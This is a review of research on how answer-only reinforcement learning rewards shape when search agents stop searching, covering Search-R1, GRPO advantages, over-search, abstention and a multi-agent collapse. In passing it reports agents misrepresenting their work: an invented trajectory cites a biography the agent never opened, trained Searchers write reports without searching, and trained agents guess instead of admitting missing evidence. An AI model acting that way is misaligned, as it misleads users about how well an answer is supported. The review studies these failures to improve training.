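# Under-searching and premature termination in search agents trained by reinforcement learning

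## How search agents are trained and what it means to stop too early

A search agent is a language model that answers questions with the help of a search engine. It writes out its reasoning, sends a query, reads the results, and repeats this until it gives an answer. Developers build such agents because a language model alone can draw only on its parametric knowledge, meaning what it can recall from its weights, which has gaps and goes out of date. An older method, retrieval-augmented generation, runs one search on the user's question and gives the model the results before it answers. One search is often not enough, because some questions, called multi-hop questions, require several linked facts, or hops. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agent can write the second query for such a question only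 after reading the first passage, because that passage names the person or place to look up next.

An agent that can search several times must decide when to stop. It may answer before it has found enough evidence, or keep searching after it has everything it needs. Many developers train search agents by reinforcement learning with an outcome reward, a score that depends only on the final answer. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches agents to stop too early, to search too much, or neither. Much of the disagreement is about how the training works.

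### The Search-R1 recipe

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, March 2025) presented what Jayadas and colleagues now call the reference recipe. It connected open-weight Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to a search engine over a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, then trained them on questions from two public datasets, Natural Questions and HotpotQA.

The prompt instructs the model to put its reasoning, queries and answer between different pairs of tags. The model then generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. When it writes the closing tag of a query, the software pauses generation, sends the query to the search engine and inserts the top three passages into the text between a pair of information tags. The model then continues generating with those passages in its context. A closing answer tag ends the trajectory, the full record of one attempt at a question (many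 papers call it a rollout). If the model produces neither a query nor an answer, the software inserts a line about rethinking the action, and this still uses up part of the search budget.

The prompt tells the model that it can search as many times as it wants, but the software allows only four actions and limits the whole text to 4,096 tokens. Read literally, the published pseudocode allows three searches and an answer. A fourth search would end the trajectory with no answer and therefore no reward.

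Jin and colleagues used an exact-match reward, which is 1 if the answer equals the reference answer after normalisation (of capital letters and punctuation, for instance) and 0 otherwise. They gave no reward for finding a relevant document and did not penalise searches. They also applied no discount for delay, so a right answer gets the same reward after three searches as after none. Some recipes use less strict outcome rewards, such as token F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. Jayadas and colleagues found that exact match alone did worst of three reward designs on a 0.8-billion-parameter model, even when they measured performance by exact match.

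Search-R1 also keeps training stable by masking retrieved tokens, which leaves them in the model's context but excludes them from the training loss. Much of a trajectory consists of retrieved passages that the model did not write, and without the mask, training would also teach the model to generate Wikipedia text. For the 7-billion-parameter base model, average exact match over seven benchmarks was 0.431 with the mask and 0.343 without it. Ordinary retrieval-augmented generation with the same model size and retriever reached 0.304. The number of search calls also rose during training, although the reward had no term for searching.

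### How a score on the answer changes the searching

At every point in a trajectory, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The product of the probabilities of all the tokens it wrote is the probability of its part of the trajectory. Reinforcement learning samples trajectories, scores them, and adjusts the weights so that the tokens in the better ones become more probable in similar contexts and the tokens in the worse ones become less probable.

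This scheme has no separate stopping mechanism. After a passage arrives, the model assigns some probability to starting another query and some to starting an answer, and training shifts the balance between them. The follow-up paper, *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), describes the loop as continuing until the model determines that it has enough information. An exact-match reward tests only the answer that follows, not that judgement.

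How far should each trajectory's probability move? The usual method for working this out is now group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics. The older method, PPO, trains a second network to predict the reward and compares the actual reward with the prediction. GRPO drops the second network. It samples a group of $G$ trajectories for the same question and compares them with one another:

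$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of trajectory $i$, and $A_i$ is its advantage, which determines whether training makes the trajectory more or less likely, and how strongly. Suppose an agent makes five attempts at a question and one is right. The mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the right attempt gets an advantage of +2 and each wrong one gets −0.5. If four of the five are right, each of them gets +0.5 and the single failure gets −2. To limit the damage from any one update, training clips how much a token's change in probability can count and penalizes drift from the original model. Jin and colleagues used PPO by default in Search-R1 and also tested GRPO with groups of five. GRPO learned faster but eventually became unstable.

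The formula gives each trajectory one advantage, which applies to every token the model wrote in it. A useful query and a pointless one in the same trajectory therefore get equal credit. The GRPO objective also averages over the tokens in each trajectory, so if two correct trajectories have equal advantages, the shorter one gets a larger update per token. Similarly, a wrong answer gets a smaller penalty per token if the trajectory is long.

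Tied rewards are a separate difficulty. If all the attempts in a group are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Outcome Rewards* that this wastes useful information, because a failed attempt that retrieved half of the evidence scores the same zero as one that retrieved none. Such ties are common on hard questions. In the training behind *FALCA* (2026), a system for long searches, about 66% of groups had no variation in reward.

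### Under-search, over-search and premature termination

Loosely, an agent under-searches when it goes on or answers without a search that it needed, and over-searches when it issues a search whose result it already knew or no longer needed. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Search Wisely*, turned this into definitions for single steps. They divide a trajectory into steps $s_1, \dots, s_N$. A retrieval step consists of reasoning, a query and the retrieved text; a non-retrieval step consists of reasoning alone. Each step yields a sub-answer $a_t$, for which there is a correct value $a_t^*$. Writing $M$ for the model's internal knowledge, they define the two errors as follows:

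- Over-search occurs when step $t$ retrieves, but $M$ and the earlier steps $s_1, \dots, s_{t-1}$ would have been enough to derive $a_t$.
- Under-search occurs when step $t$ does not retrieve and $a_t \neq a_t^*$.

Neither definition quite matches everyday usage. The test for under-search checks whether a step's answer is correct, so it counts a step that misreads a good passage but misses a lucky guess. Over-search depends on what the model could have recalled, which the trajectory does not show. Wu and colleagues therefore had the trained agents answer each sub-question without searching, and arrived at a figure of 27.7% unnecessary search steps for Search-R1.

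Premature termination is a fault of the whole trajectory, in which the agent answers before the retrieved evidence supports an answer. An agent that under-searches at an early step can notice the gap and fill it with a later query, so the trajectory does not end prematurely. An agent can also stop too early and still be right if it guesses correctly. Trajectories cut off by the software are a different case, because the agent did not decide to stop. *LexiHorizon* (2026) describes limited context budgets that end training trajectories before the agent has enough evidence, sometimes before it has given any answer.

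Early stopping also occurs in larger models and on tasks other than trivia. *CAVEAT* (2026) tests agents on shopping tasks and reports "premature search closure". In all 50 episodes that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the hard set, it stopped on page 1 of 88 and bought a product that met the requirements, although a better one was deeper in the results. This shows that a recent frontier model stops early, but not that outcome rewards caused it to.

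### One question, three trajectories

In an invented example, a model makes three attempts to answer the question "In which town was the architect of the Veldmoor Observatory born?" The reference answer is Corrick. The encyclopaedia page on the observatory names the architect as Ilse Tarrant, and the page on Tarrant gives her birthplace.

In the first attempt, the agent answers from memory without searching. It reasons that Tarrant designed the building, has an impression that she came from Corrick, and answers Corrick. In another, it stops after one hop. It looks up the observatory, reads that Tarrant designed it from her office in Dunmere, and answers Dunmere. In the remaining attempt, it looks up the observatory and then Tarrant, reads that she was born in Corrick, and runs one more search on the town before answering.

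| Trajectory | Searches needed | Searches performed | What the agent tells the user | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from memory | 2 | 0 | "Her published biography gives Corrick." | 1 |
| Stops after one hop | 2 | 1 | "The observatory's page places her in Dunmere." | 0 |
| Searches past the answer | 2 | 3 | "Corrick." | 1 |

An agent that does not reliably know either fact needs two searches, so the depth needed is two. If the model could always recall both facts, the depth needed would be zero, and every search in the longest trajectory would be over-search on the strict definition. The performed depth is the searching and reading shown in the trajectory. The reported depth is how much searching and reading the final answer says or implies the agent did, and it can be higher or lower than the performed depth. The attempt from memory cites a biography that the agent never opened.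 This is an overclaim, meaning a statement by an agent about its own work that its trajectory contradicts. The agent that stopped after one hop did too little work but reported it accurately, while the agent that searched three times did not mention any of its work.

A Search-R1 agent returns only a short phrase, so it has much less room to misreport anything than an agent that writes paragraphs. The exact-match score in this example depends only on the town's name, so the sentence around it has no effect on training. In *CAVEAT*, agents often stated that they had searched enough, in both failed and successful episodes.

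The three rewards, 1, 0 and 1, have a mean of about 0.67 and a standard deviation of about 0.47. The GRPO formula therefore gives an advantage of +0.71 to both the attempt from memory and the one that searched past the answer, and −1.41 to the one that stopped after one hop. This makes answering with no search more probable, along with the superfluous search on Corrick. The query about the observatory was the right first move, but it becomes less probable because the failed attempt lowers its probability and the successful attempt that began with the same query restores only half of the loss.

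If the model's memory had been wrong, the rewards would be 0, 0 and 1. The attempt from memory would get −0.71 and the one with three searches would get +1.41, so the same reward and formula would favour searching. Whether training encourages searching therefore depends on how often guesses succeed on the training questions and how often searches do. An experiment in Jin and colleagues' follow-up is consistent with this. An agent trained with a search engine that returned random noise learned to avoid retrieval altogether.

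The original paper by Jin and colleagues includes a real trajectory with a superfluous search. Asked where the singer behind the fragrance Curious was born, the agent looks up the fragrance, finds Britney Spears, looks up her birthplace, and reads that it is McComb, Mississippi. It then searches for the location of McComb before giving that answer. Jin and colleagues regard the extra search as self-verification. By Wu and colleagues' definition it is over-search, since the agent had already read which state McComb is in. Both descriptions are fair, because the search found no error but the agent could not have been certain of that beforehand. The outcome reward does not settle the matter, because it is 1 with or without the extra search.

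### Beyond Search-R1

Later systems have advanced well beyond Search-R1, and results about its stopping behaviour may not apply to them. The follow-up study raised the 3-billion-parameter base model's average from 0.303 to 0.389 just by adding a reward for correct formatting, which suggests that part of the original agent's trouble was in using the tags at all. Developers now train for much longer searches, partly to do well on tests such as BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. Trajectories in *REDSearcher* (2026) often reach 128,000 tokens, compared with Search-R1's 4,096. Gao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ten Turns*, used large-scale asynchronous training to make long searches practical. Others changed the reward. *LexiHorizon* adds a capped bonus for tool calls, which a trajectory receives only if its answer also earned some reward. Huang and colleagues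 kept the outcome reward and gave extra credit to queries that brought in new evidence, which raised average F1 from 51.25 to 54.34 on a 4-billion-parameter model.

These designs reflect three main diagnoses. The first is that answer-only rewards teach agents to stop early, because a remembered or lucky answer gets the same reward as a researched one. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) lists answering without searching among the faults that emerge under such training. The second is that the same rewards teach agents to search too much, because an unnecessary query carries no penalty, so *SAAS* (2026) aims to curb redundant searches. The third emphasizes training conditions, especially how much searching the questions require and how many turns the software permits. *Beyond Ten Turns* reports that limits of ten turns or fewer restrict the complex strategies agents can learn.

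## The view that answer-only rewards teach agents to stop early

Under an answer-only reward, an agent can answer now and be rewarded if it is right, but if it searches again first, it may never get to answer. Several research groups argue that this teaches agents to stop before they have enough evidence. They cite agents that search less as training goes on and agents that guess when they have found nothing. They propose rewarding the searching itself, having a second model supervise it, or penalizing wrong answers.

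### When stopping pays

Suppose that an agent has run a search or two and has a candidate answer. Let $p_{\text{now}}$ be the chance that this answer is right. Under exact match, this is also the expected reward for answering immediately. If the agent keeps searching, it has to finish within its search budget, which happens with probability $f$, and its later answer then has to be right, which happens with probability $p_{\text{later}}$. The expected reward for continuing is the product of the two, so stopping pays when

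$$p_{\text{now}} > f \, p_{\text{later}}$$

In an invented example, the current answer has a 0.30 chance of being right, and more searching would raise this to 0.45. If the agent has a 40% risk of using up its turns before answering, continuing gives it a 0.60 × 0.45 = 0.27 chance of being right, so it does better to stop. With a risk of only 5%, that chance rises to 0.95 × 0.45, or about 0.43, and continuing is better. The break-even point is a risk of one in three.

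The inequality has no term for evidence, so a 0.30 chance based on a vague memory counts the same as a 0.30 chance based on a passage the agent has read.

Training favours whichever choice earned more reward on average, without the agent calculating any of this itself. Those averages depend on the agent's current skill. Early in training, the agent writes poor queries and often fails to finish, so $f$ and $p_{\text{later}}$ both start low, and stopping may earn more reward even where a more skilled agent would do better to continue. If training makes searching rare at that point, the agent doesn't get the practice it needs to improve.

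Jayadas and colleagues measured how often their small agents failed to finish on four multi-hop benchmarks. Agents trained on exact match used up their turns or gave no readable answer in 22.8% of attempts, compared with 5.0% for agents whose reward gave credit for partly correct answers and for correct formatting. With a 22.8% risk of failing to finish, continuing would be worth about 0.35 in the example above, which is still better than stopping. The exact-match agents also had an incentive to stop sooner but did not learn to. They searched until their turns ran out in 22.0% of attempts, compared with 4.6% for the other group, which is the opposite of what this view predicts.

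Larger agents built for long searches fit the prediction better. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) reports that tool calls fell at the start of training as agents learned to avoid trajectories that exceeded the length limit, although this also happened under the paper's own, more detailed reward. After outcome-only training, a 30-billion-parameter agent, much larger than those usually tested, cited fewer web pages than it had before reinforcement learning and satisfied fewer of the detailed criteria used to grade its work. In the case studies, it tended to terminate prematurely, finding an answer from the last few hops of a question and skipping the question's other conditions.

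### A lucky guess and an unfinished search

With an answer-only reward, GRPO treats a lucky answer the same as a researched one. Suppose an agent makes four attempts at an invented three-hop question: "Which river runs past the school attended by the composer of *The Salt Road*?" The agent must find the composer, then the school, then the river.

| Attempt | Searches | Outcome | Reward | Advantage |
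|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses a river from memory | 0 | Right by luck | 1 | +1 |
| Finds the composer, then guesses | 1 | Wrong | 0 | −1 |
| Finds the composer, school and river | 3 | Right | 1 | +1 |
| Finds the composer and school, then runs out of turns | 6 | No answer | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward and standard deviation are both 0.5, which gives the advantages in the last column. Training reinforces the guess and the answer that took three searches equally. It also discourages all six queries in the unfinished attempt, including the two that found the composer and the school, because every token in a trajectory gets the same advantage.

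The effect on the agent's first action is even worse. The one attempt that began by answering has an advantage of +1, while the three that began by searching have advantages that add up to −1. Training on this group therefore pushes the agent towards answering immediately, even though one of the searches succeeded and another was on the right track.

GRPO's averaging over tokens also favours the guess over the successful search. If the guess took 40 tokens and the search took 200, each token of the guess gets an update five times as large.

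A single group proves little because its result may be luck, which evens out over many groups. If guesses on this question are right 30% of the time and searched attempts 45%, guesses will earn less than the group average over many groups, and training will discourage them. GRPO is therefore a noisy way of applying the stopping inequality, and it favours guessing only where guessing earns more. This works only if the agent still makes both kinds of attempt, because once it stops searching altogether, no group contains a searched attempt that could outscore the guesses.

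### Searching that disappears during training

Several training runs show tool use falling while the reward rises. In *EG-GRPO* (2026), agents trained with ordinary GRPO made sharply fewer tool calls as training went on. The share of the necessary evidence they found did not rise steadily, which suggests that they were not just writing better queries. When the researchers added credit for individual steps that brought in evidence, tool calls fell more slowly and the share of evidence found kept increasing. The final rewards were similar or slightly better, so the extra searching improved the support for the answers more than it improved the score.

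The pattern also appears outside search. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) compared ReTool with another training method on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Under ReTool, training accuracy improved while the model increasingly answered without tools. Under the other method, the model kept using tools and did better on held-out questions, which suggests the tools were still useful.

*Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) describes an agent with a tool for examining cropped parts of an image. Its accuracy on spatial questions rose to 59.2% as its rate of tool use fell from about 20% to about 2%. The paper hypothesizes that tool-based attempts are harder to optimize because the model has to call the tool correctly, process the new image and combine visual information over several turns. This resembles the beginner's disadvantage in search. But the agent may not have needed the tool for most of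 these questions, since its accuracy rose as it used the tool less.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MultiAgent-OPD*, recorded the most complete collapse. Their system has three roles, all played by one 4-billion-parameter model with different prompts. A Leader breaks the question into subtasks, Searchers look things up and write reports, and an Answerer answers from the reports the Leader selects. In one variant, they trained the Searchers on whether the team's final answer was right, and tested the system on the same 1,000 questions every 100 steps. The last column below is the share of right answers divided by the share of attempts that produced an answer.

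| Training step | Exact match (%) | No recorded search (%) | Gave a final answer (%) | Right, among those that answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27.0 | 1.2 | 64.8 | 42 |
| 200 | 30.9 | 0.4 | 78.8 | 39 |
| 300 | 26.0 | 0.5 | 49.9 | 52 |
| 400 | 21.8 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 22 |
| 500 | 19.2 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 19 |

The system stopped searching between steps 300 and 400. Over the same period, the share of attempts it finished rose from half to nearly all, while its accuracy when it did answer fell from about 52% to 22%. These changes largely cancelled out, so exact match fell by only 4.2 points. The Searchers kept writing reports without looking anything up. In the final test of 20,000 attempts, the system never searched, yet 99.5% of attempts contained subtasks and reports.

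The stopping inequality does not fully explain this. At step 300, searching was worth 0.499 × 0.52, or about 0.26, and answering without searching was worth about 0.22, so on average the system should have kept searching. However, a guess was more likely to be counted as correct in training than in the test, because the Answerer produced five candidate answers during training and the team's outcome counted as correct if any one of them matched. This also helped attempts that had searched, so it is unclear how much it favored answering without searching.

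After the model stopped searching, its correct answers from memory kept it from starting again. GRPO compared five attempts at each question, none of which now included a search. On questions the model could sometimes answer from memory, the correct attempts got positive advantages, which reinforced answering without searching. When a question needed a search, all five attempts usually failed and got the same reward, so the model learned nothing from them.

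A small bonus for searching did not prevent the collapse. Up to a tenth of the Leader's reward depended on how many steps included a search, but when none of the attempts in a group searched, they all got a bonus of zero. Sun and colleagues conclude that answer rewards failed to sustain retrieval in this setup, but they did not isolate which training choice was responsible.

### Supervision from a second model

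Their solution was distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher. They first trained a simpler system with one Searcher and one Answerer, then froze it and used it to supervise the Searchers in the full team. For each token that a Searcher writes, the advantage is

$$A = \beta \, (\log q_{\text{teacher}} - \log q_{\text{student}})$$

Here $q_{\text{student}}$ is the probability the student assigned to the token when generating it, $q_{\text{teacher}}$ is the probability the teacher assigns to it in the same context, and $\beta$ is 0.01. The advantage is positive if the teacher would have been more likely than the student to generate that token.

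Suppose a Searcher has read one unhelpful passage. The student assigns a probability of 0.9 to writing its report and 0.1 to making another query, while the teacher assigns 0.2 and 0.8. If the student writes the report, the start of the report gets an advantage of about −0.015. If it searches again, the start of the query gets about +0.021. Neither figure depends on whether the team eventually answers correctly, so a premature report still gets a negative advantage when a lucky guess makes the final answer right, and a sensible query keeps its positive advantage when another part of the team fails. The Searchers also continue to learn from questions that every attempt gets wrong.

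With this supervision, the system averaged 38.7% exact match over seven benchmarks and made 5.4 searches per attempt. The collapsed variant scored 17.8%, below the 28.6% that the same team scored before any training. Training the other two roles while giving the Searchers no direct training yielded 29.8%, so in this design answer rewards for the Searchers were worse than no direct training. Imitating an untrained teacher also helped little (29.5%), which suggests that the benefit came from imitating a model that had learned to search.

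That teacher fits poorly with the view that answer rewards destroy searching. Its own Searcher got 90% of its reward from the final answer and the rest from a search bonus, which reached its maximum at two search steps. The teacher still made 2.9 searches per attempt and scored 36.1%. A Search-R1 agent built on the same 4-billion-parameter model reached 33.4%, which makes a similar collapse unlikely. Several Searchers sharing one answer-based reward may be much more prone to collapse than a single agent. Sun and colleagues did not repeat their training runs to see how often the collapse occurs.

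### Training the search before the answer

*Beyond Outcome Reward* addresses the more common design, in which one agent both searches and answers. Its researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on exact match, then looked for three faults in their trajectories on seven benchmarks:

- **No search:** the agent answers from memory although the question requires outside information.
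- **Duplicate queries:** it sends the same query more than once.
- **Invalid searches:** it writes a malformed search command, or a query that is blank or consists only of punctuation.

The smaller agent had at least one of these faults in 23.4% of its trajectories. Its search results contained the right answer in 43.2% of the faulty trajectories and 64.5% of the others. Its exact-match accuracy was 19.8% on the faulty trajectories and 52.0% on the others. The larger agent's accuracy was 17.4% on faulty trajectories and 56.9% on the others.

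These gaps probably overstate the damage. Hard questions are more likely to produce both repeated queries and wrong answers, so some of the faulty trajectories would have failed anyway. For the smaller agent, combining the published accuracies of 19.8% and 52.0% in the stated proportions gives about 44.5% overall, but the paper reports 36.0%.

Only one of the three faults is a failure to search enough, since a duplicate query wastes effort and an invalid one is a failure to use the tool. The paper's figures combine all three, so they support a broader claim that answer-only rewards leave agents with poor search habits. That claim is also limited, because one of the faults was present in only a third of the smaller agent's retrieval failures and a fifth of the larger agent's. Most failed searches used valid queries without repetition but did not find the answer.

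The proposed method, DeSA, trains the agent in two stages. The first rewards it for retrieving text that contains the reference answer, whatever it then says. The second switches to exact match. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the results were as follows:

| | Trained on exact match only | After DeSA's search stage | After DeSA's answer stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectories with a fault (%) | 23.4 | 14.6 | 7.0 |
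| Answer present in search results (%) | 59.5 | 62.6 | 64.5 |
| Exact match (%) | 36.0 | 29.2 | 40.3 |

The average across all seven benchmarks, each counted equally, rose from 0.336 to 0.363 for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 0.396 to 0.418 for the 7-billion-parameter model. Training the smaller model on both rewards at once, with equal weight, reached only 0.350. The order of the rewards seems to matter, perhaps because an agent that already retrieves good evidence gets more rewards for using it.

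The agent's searching improved during the answer stage, even though that stage used the answer-only reward that the paper criticizes. Faults fell by half, and the search results contained the answer more often. This fits the stopping inequality. An agent that has learned to search has a higher $p_{\text{later}}$, so the same reward gives it a reason to keep searching.

Rewarding searches can also make an agent's answers worse. When the first stage ran for more than about 50 steps, the agent retrieved the answer more and more often but abruptly became worse at stating it. The researchers therefore switched to the second stage just before that point. When they switched later, the agent needed much more training to recover.

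### Guessing when the evidence is missing

An agent that cannot find the evidence can either guess or abstain, which means declining to answer. Exact match scores both an abstention and a wrong answer as 0, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) tested the effect of answer-only rewards on an agent. They removed passages that gave the answer to a question from the search index, and kept searching the index until they found no more. The prompt allowed the agent to abstain. Before training with the Search-R1 recipe, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters abstained on 47% of these questions. After training, it abstained on 3% to 14%, depending on the run, and the drop took at most 100 steps.

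The untrained model was not especially good at noticing missing evidence, though. All the models tested abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was available. Training removed mostly a general readiness to decline to answer.

#### The threshold for answering

To restore abstention, Yang and colleagues put a price on wrong answers. Their reward depends on whether the agent retrieved the primary passage, which is the one that establishes the answer:

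- A right answer earns 1 if the agent retrieved the primary passage and 0.25 if it did not.
- A wrong answer costs a penalty $\lambda$, which they set to 0.10.
- Abstaining earns 0 if the evidence was available and 1 if it was not.

Let $g$ be the reward for a right answer, so $g$ is either 1 or 0.25, and let $p$ be the chance of being right. On a question whose evidence is available, answering has an expected reward of $pg - (1-p)\lambda$, and abstaining has a reward of 0. Answering is better when $pg + p\lambda > \lambda$, which rearranges to

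$$p > \frac{\lambda}{g + \lambda}$$

If the agent has the primary passage, it should answer when its chance of being right exceeds 0.10/1.10, or about 9%. Without the passage, the threshold is 0.10/0.35, or about 29%. Under exact match, $\lambda$ is zero, so the threshold is zero and the agent should always guess.

These figures understate the incentive to abstain, because an agent that has not found the primary passage cannot be sure that it exists. If the evidence is missing with probability $u$, abstaining has an expected reward of $u$, and the agent should answer only if its overall chance of being right is above $(\lambda + u)/(g + \lambda)$. Without the primary passage, this threshold is 57% when $u$ is 0.10.

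Ordinary GRPO interferes with this calculation. Suppose that two of four attempts at an answerable question abstain and the other two give wrong answers. With a penalty of 0.10, the rewards are 0, 0, −0.10 and −0.10. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. A penalty of 10 would give the same advantages, so in groups like this the size of the penalty makes no difference. When Yang and colleagues used the standard formula with a penalty of 0.10, the trained agent abstained on 61–79% of questions that it could have answered. They then subtracted the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, which preserved the penalty's size relative to the other rewards.

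#### What the new reward achieved

Yang and colleagues also studied agents that stop at the first plausible answer. They added eight paraphrased copies of a false claim, which they call echoes, to the search index and left the true evidence in place. The echoes filled the top search results. Search-R1's average fell from 2.52 searches per question to 1.94, and it switched to the false answer on 69% of the questions it had answered correctly without the echoes. Raising its limit from four searches to eight barely changed the number it ran, so it was usually stopping before the limit forced it to.

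Stopping early was a large part of the problem. On questions they had previously got right, the three agents adopted the false answer 25–34% of the time when they reached the primary passage despite the eight echoes, and 70–85% of the time when they did not reach it.

The full EchoSpec method adds two things to the new reward. Before reinforcement learning, the model learns from example trajectories that continue past misleading results to the primary passage. During reinforcement learning, it gets a bonus for retrieving the right pages, whatever it answers. The researchers also trained a version with the new reward but without the examples, which makes it possible to see what each part contributed. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model:

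| | Untrained | Exact match | New reward without examples | Full EchoSpec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains when evidence is missing (%) | 49.2 | 1.4 | 32.5 | 37.6 |
| Reaches the primary passage despite eight echoes (%) | 7.1 | 15.9 | 9.4 | 25.8 |
| Switches to the false answer (%) | 58.8 | 67.7 | 69.4 | 28.9 |
| Exact match on seven ordinary benchmarks (%) | 28.8 | 36.5 | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Right when it chooses to answer, same benchmarks (%) | 41.1 | 37.2 | 42.4 | 47.1 |

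The new reward alone restored most of the abstention, but the agent reached the evidence less often than the one trained on exact match and was just as easily misled. Its searching improved only with the examples. A penalty for wrong answers can therefore teach an agent not to guess without teaching it how to find the missing evidence.

Even the full method did not restore abstention to its original level, and the agent also declined to answer in 27.8% of cases where the evidence was available. It gave somewhat fewer right answers overall than the agent trained on exact match, but a larger share of the answers it gave were right. Whether that is better depends on how much a wrong answer would harm the user.

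One result in the same experiments counts against the view that answer-only rewards reduce searching. With a different search engine and no echoes, the untrained model ran 1.22 searches per question and the version trained on exact match ran 2.51. The trained version searched more, but it answered too readily for the evidence it had and almost never said that it could not answer.

### Small models and a single collapse

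Most of this evidence comes from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, working with a fixed copy of Wikipedia and a limit of a few searches. The 30-billion-parameter agent in *Chaining the Evidence* is the main exception. The frontier model in *CAVEAT* stopped early too, but that experiment did not compare training rewards. In *MultiAgent-OPD*, searching stopped entirely. That result is the most extreme and the hardest to generalize, because it happened in one multi-agent design, and a simpler version of that design kept searching under a similar reward.

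Results on SeekBench, a benchmark of how agents use evidence, go against the claim that training makes agents answer too soon. *AdaSearch* (2025) retested the released 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 model and found that it searched on every question, including those it could have answered from memory. This rules out a collapse like the one in *MultiAgent-OPD*, but an agent can search every time and still stop too soon, as Search-R1 did when it encountered the echoes. *SAAS* goes further and attributes severe over-search to outcome rewards.

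## The view that answer-only rewards teach agents to search too much

An outcome reward does not penalize searching. A search that helps makes the agent more likely to earn the reward, and one that only confirms what the agent already knew leaves the reward unchanged. Several research groups argue that this leads agents to search by default, even on questions they could answer from memory, and to keep searching after they have all the evidence they need. Users then wait longer and pay for the extra computation. The extra passages may also mislead the agent and make its answers worse.

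### How searching becomes the default

GRPO provides no training signal when every attempt at a question earns the same reward, and this favours searching. In a hypothetical training set, the model can recall the answers to half of the questions and has to look up the rest. It makes five attempts at each question, two with a search and three without.

If the agent can recall the answer, all five attempts are right, so every advantage is zero. If it has to look the answer up, the two attempts that search are right and the three guesses are wrong, so the searches get +1.22 each and the guesses get −0.82. The training signal therefore comes only from questions that need a search, and it favors searching. An agent that cannot tell the two kinds of question apart will start searching on both, and the reward won't correct the unnecessary searches.

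The stopping inequality also implies more searching while the agent has most of its budget left. The agent will almost certainly finish within it, so even a small gain in accuracy makes another search worthwhile.

*SAAS* reports this effect in an agent trained from scratch with an outcome reward. The share of trajectories without a search fell almost to zero by step 50. The redundant search ratio, which is the share of searches made after the agent had already retrieved sufficient evidence, rose throughout training to about 50%. In later tests, agents with 3, 4 and 7 billion parameters, all trained with ordinary GRPO, searched on every benchmark question that they could have answered from memory.

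The habit was partly justified, though, because the model could answer only 12.7% of the questions without searching at step 100 and 24.3% at step 300. Searching was therefore the right choice for at least three quarters of the questions. The objection to always searching applies only to the remaining questions and to searches made after the model had all the evidence it needed.

In *AutoSearch*, Sun, Chong and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they removed the part of the training reward that encouraged their 3-billion-parameter agent to stop once it could answer correctly. Average searches per question rose from 1.36 to 3.28, and exact match slipped from 44.3% to 43.3%. The agent also stopped adjusting to the question, averaging 3.24 searches on Natural Questions, where one is usually enough, and 3.38 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where most questions need several. However, it still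 got a bonus for searches that improved its provisional answer, so it had more reason to search than an agent trained on outcomes alone. Search-R1 is better evidence because it is trained on outcomes alone. In the same experiments, it made few searches early in training and substantially more later.

### Testing each step of a trajectory

Wu and colleagues measured over-search and under-search in two agents built on Qwen2.5-7B, Search-R1 and R1-Searcher. Both were trained with outcome-based reinforcement learning, R1-Searcher in two stages. The questions came from four multi-hop datasets: HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle. A larger model, QwQ-32B, divided each trajectory into steps.

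To test whether a search step was needed, Wu and colleagues cut the trajectory off just before the query, keeping the agent's reasoning and everything it had read so far. They added a sentence in the agent's voice saying it would answer from its own knowledge, then let it continue. The step counted as over-search if QwQ-32B judged the new answer equivalent to the one the agent had given after searching. For a step without a search, GPT-4o wrote a reference answer, and the step counted as under-search if the agent's answer did not match it.

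| | Search-R1 | R1-Searcher |
|---|---|---|
| Search steps that counted as over-search (%) | 27.7 | 20.2 |
| Non-search steps that counted as under-search (%) | 34.0 | 63 |

Both agents made both errors, and the agent with less over-search had more under-search. The percentages in the two rows have different denominators, so they do not show which error was more common. R1-Searcher was wrong in over 72% of its non-search steps on questions where it never searched. Search-R1 had trouble when it searched more, with an error rate of 48.7% in the non-search steps of trajectories with four searches.

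A second analysis compared the number of searches with the number of hops that the creators of MuSiQue and Bamboogle recorded for each question. Search-R1 ran more searches than there were hops on 51.2% of MuSiQue questions and 40.8% of Bamboogle questions, compared with 10.6% and 6.4% for R1-Searcher. Wu and colleagues treat the surplus as a strong sign of over-search, but their results suggest that many of the extra searches may have been attempts to recover from failed lookups. On MuSiQue, Search-R1 was right on about 17% of the questions where it ran surplus searches and on 31% of those where the number of searches matched the number of hops.

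The over-search rate also depends heavily on the test. Several of the same researchers used a different test a few months later in *HiPRAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). It gave the model only the search query, as a standalone question, and compared the model's answer with the one from the original step. Agents trained without *HiPRAG*'s new reward had over-search rates of 3.8% to 8.4%. The rates differ partly because a standalone question tests only memory, while the older test also let the agent work out an answer from passages it had already read. *HiPRAG* also argues that the sentence added in the older test can clash with the agent's reasoning and produce unnatural answers.

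The size of a claimed reduction in over-search depends on the baseline. *HiPRAG*'s abstract compares its method's over-search rate of 2.3% with a rate of over 27% in earlier work. The paper's own baseline, which used the same model and training algorithm and was measured with the same test, had a rate of 5.2%.

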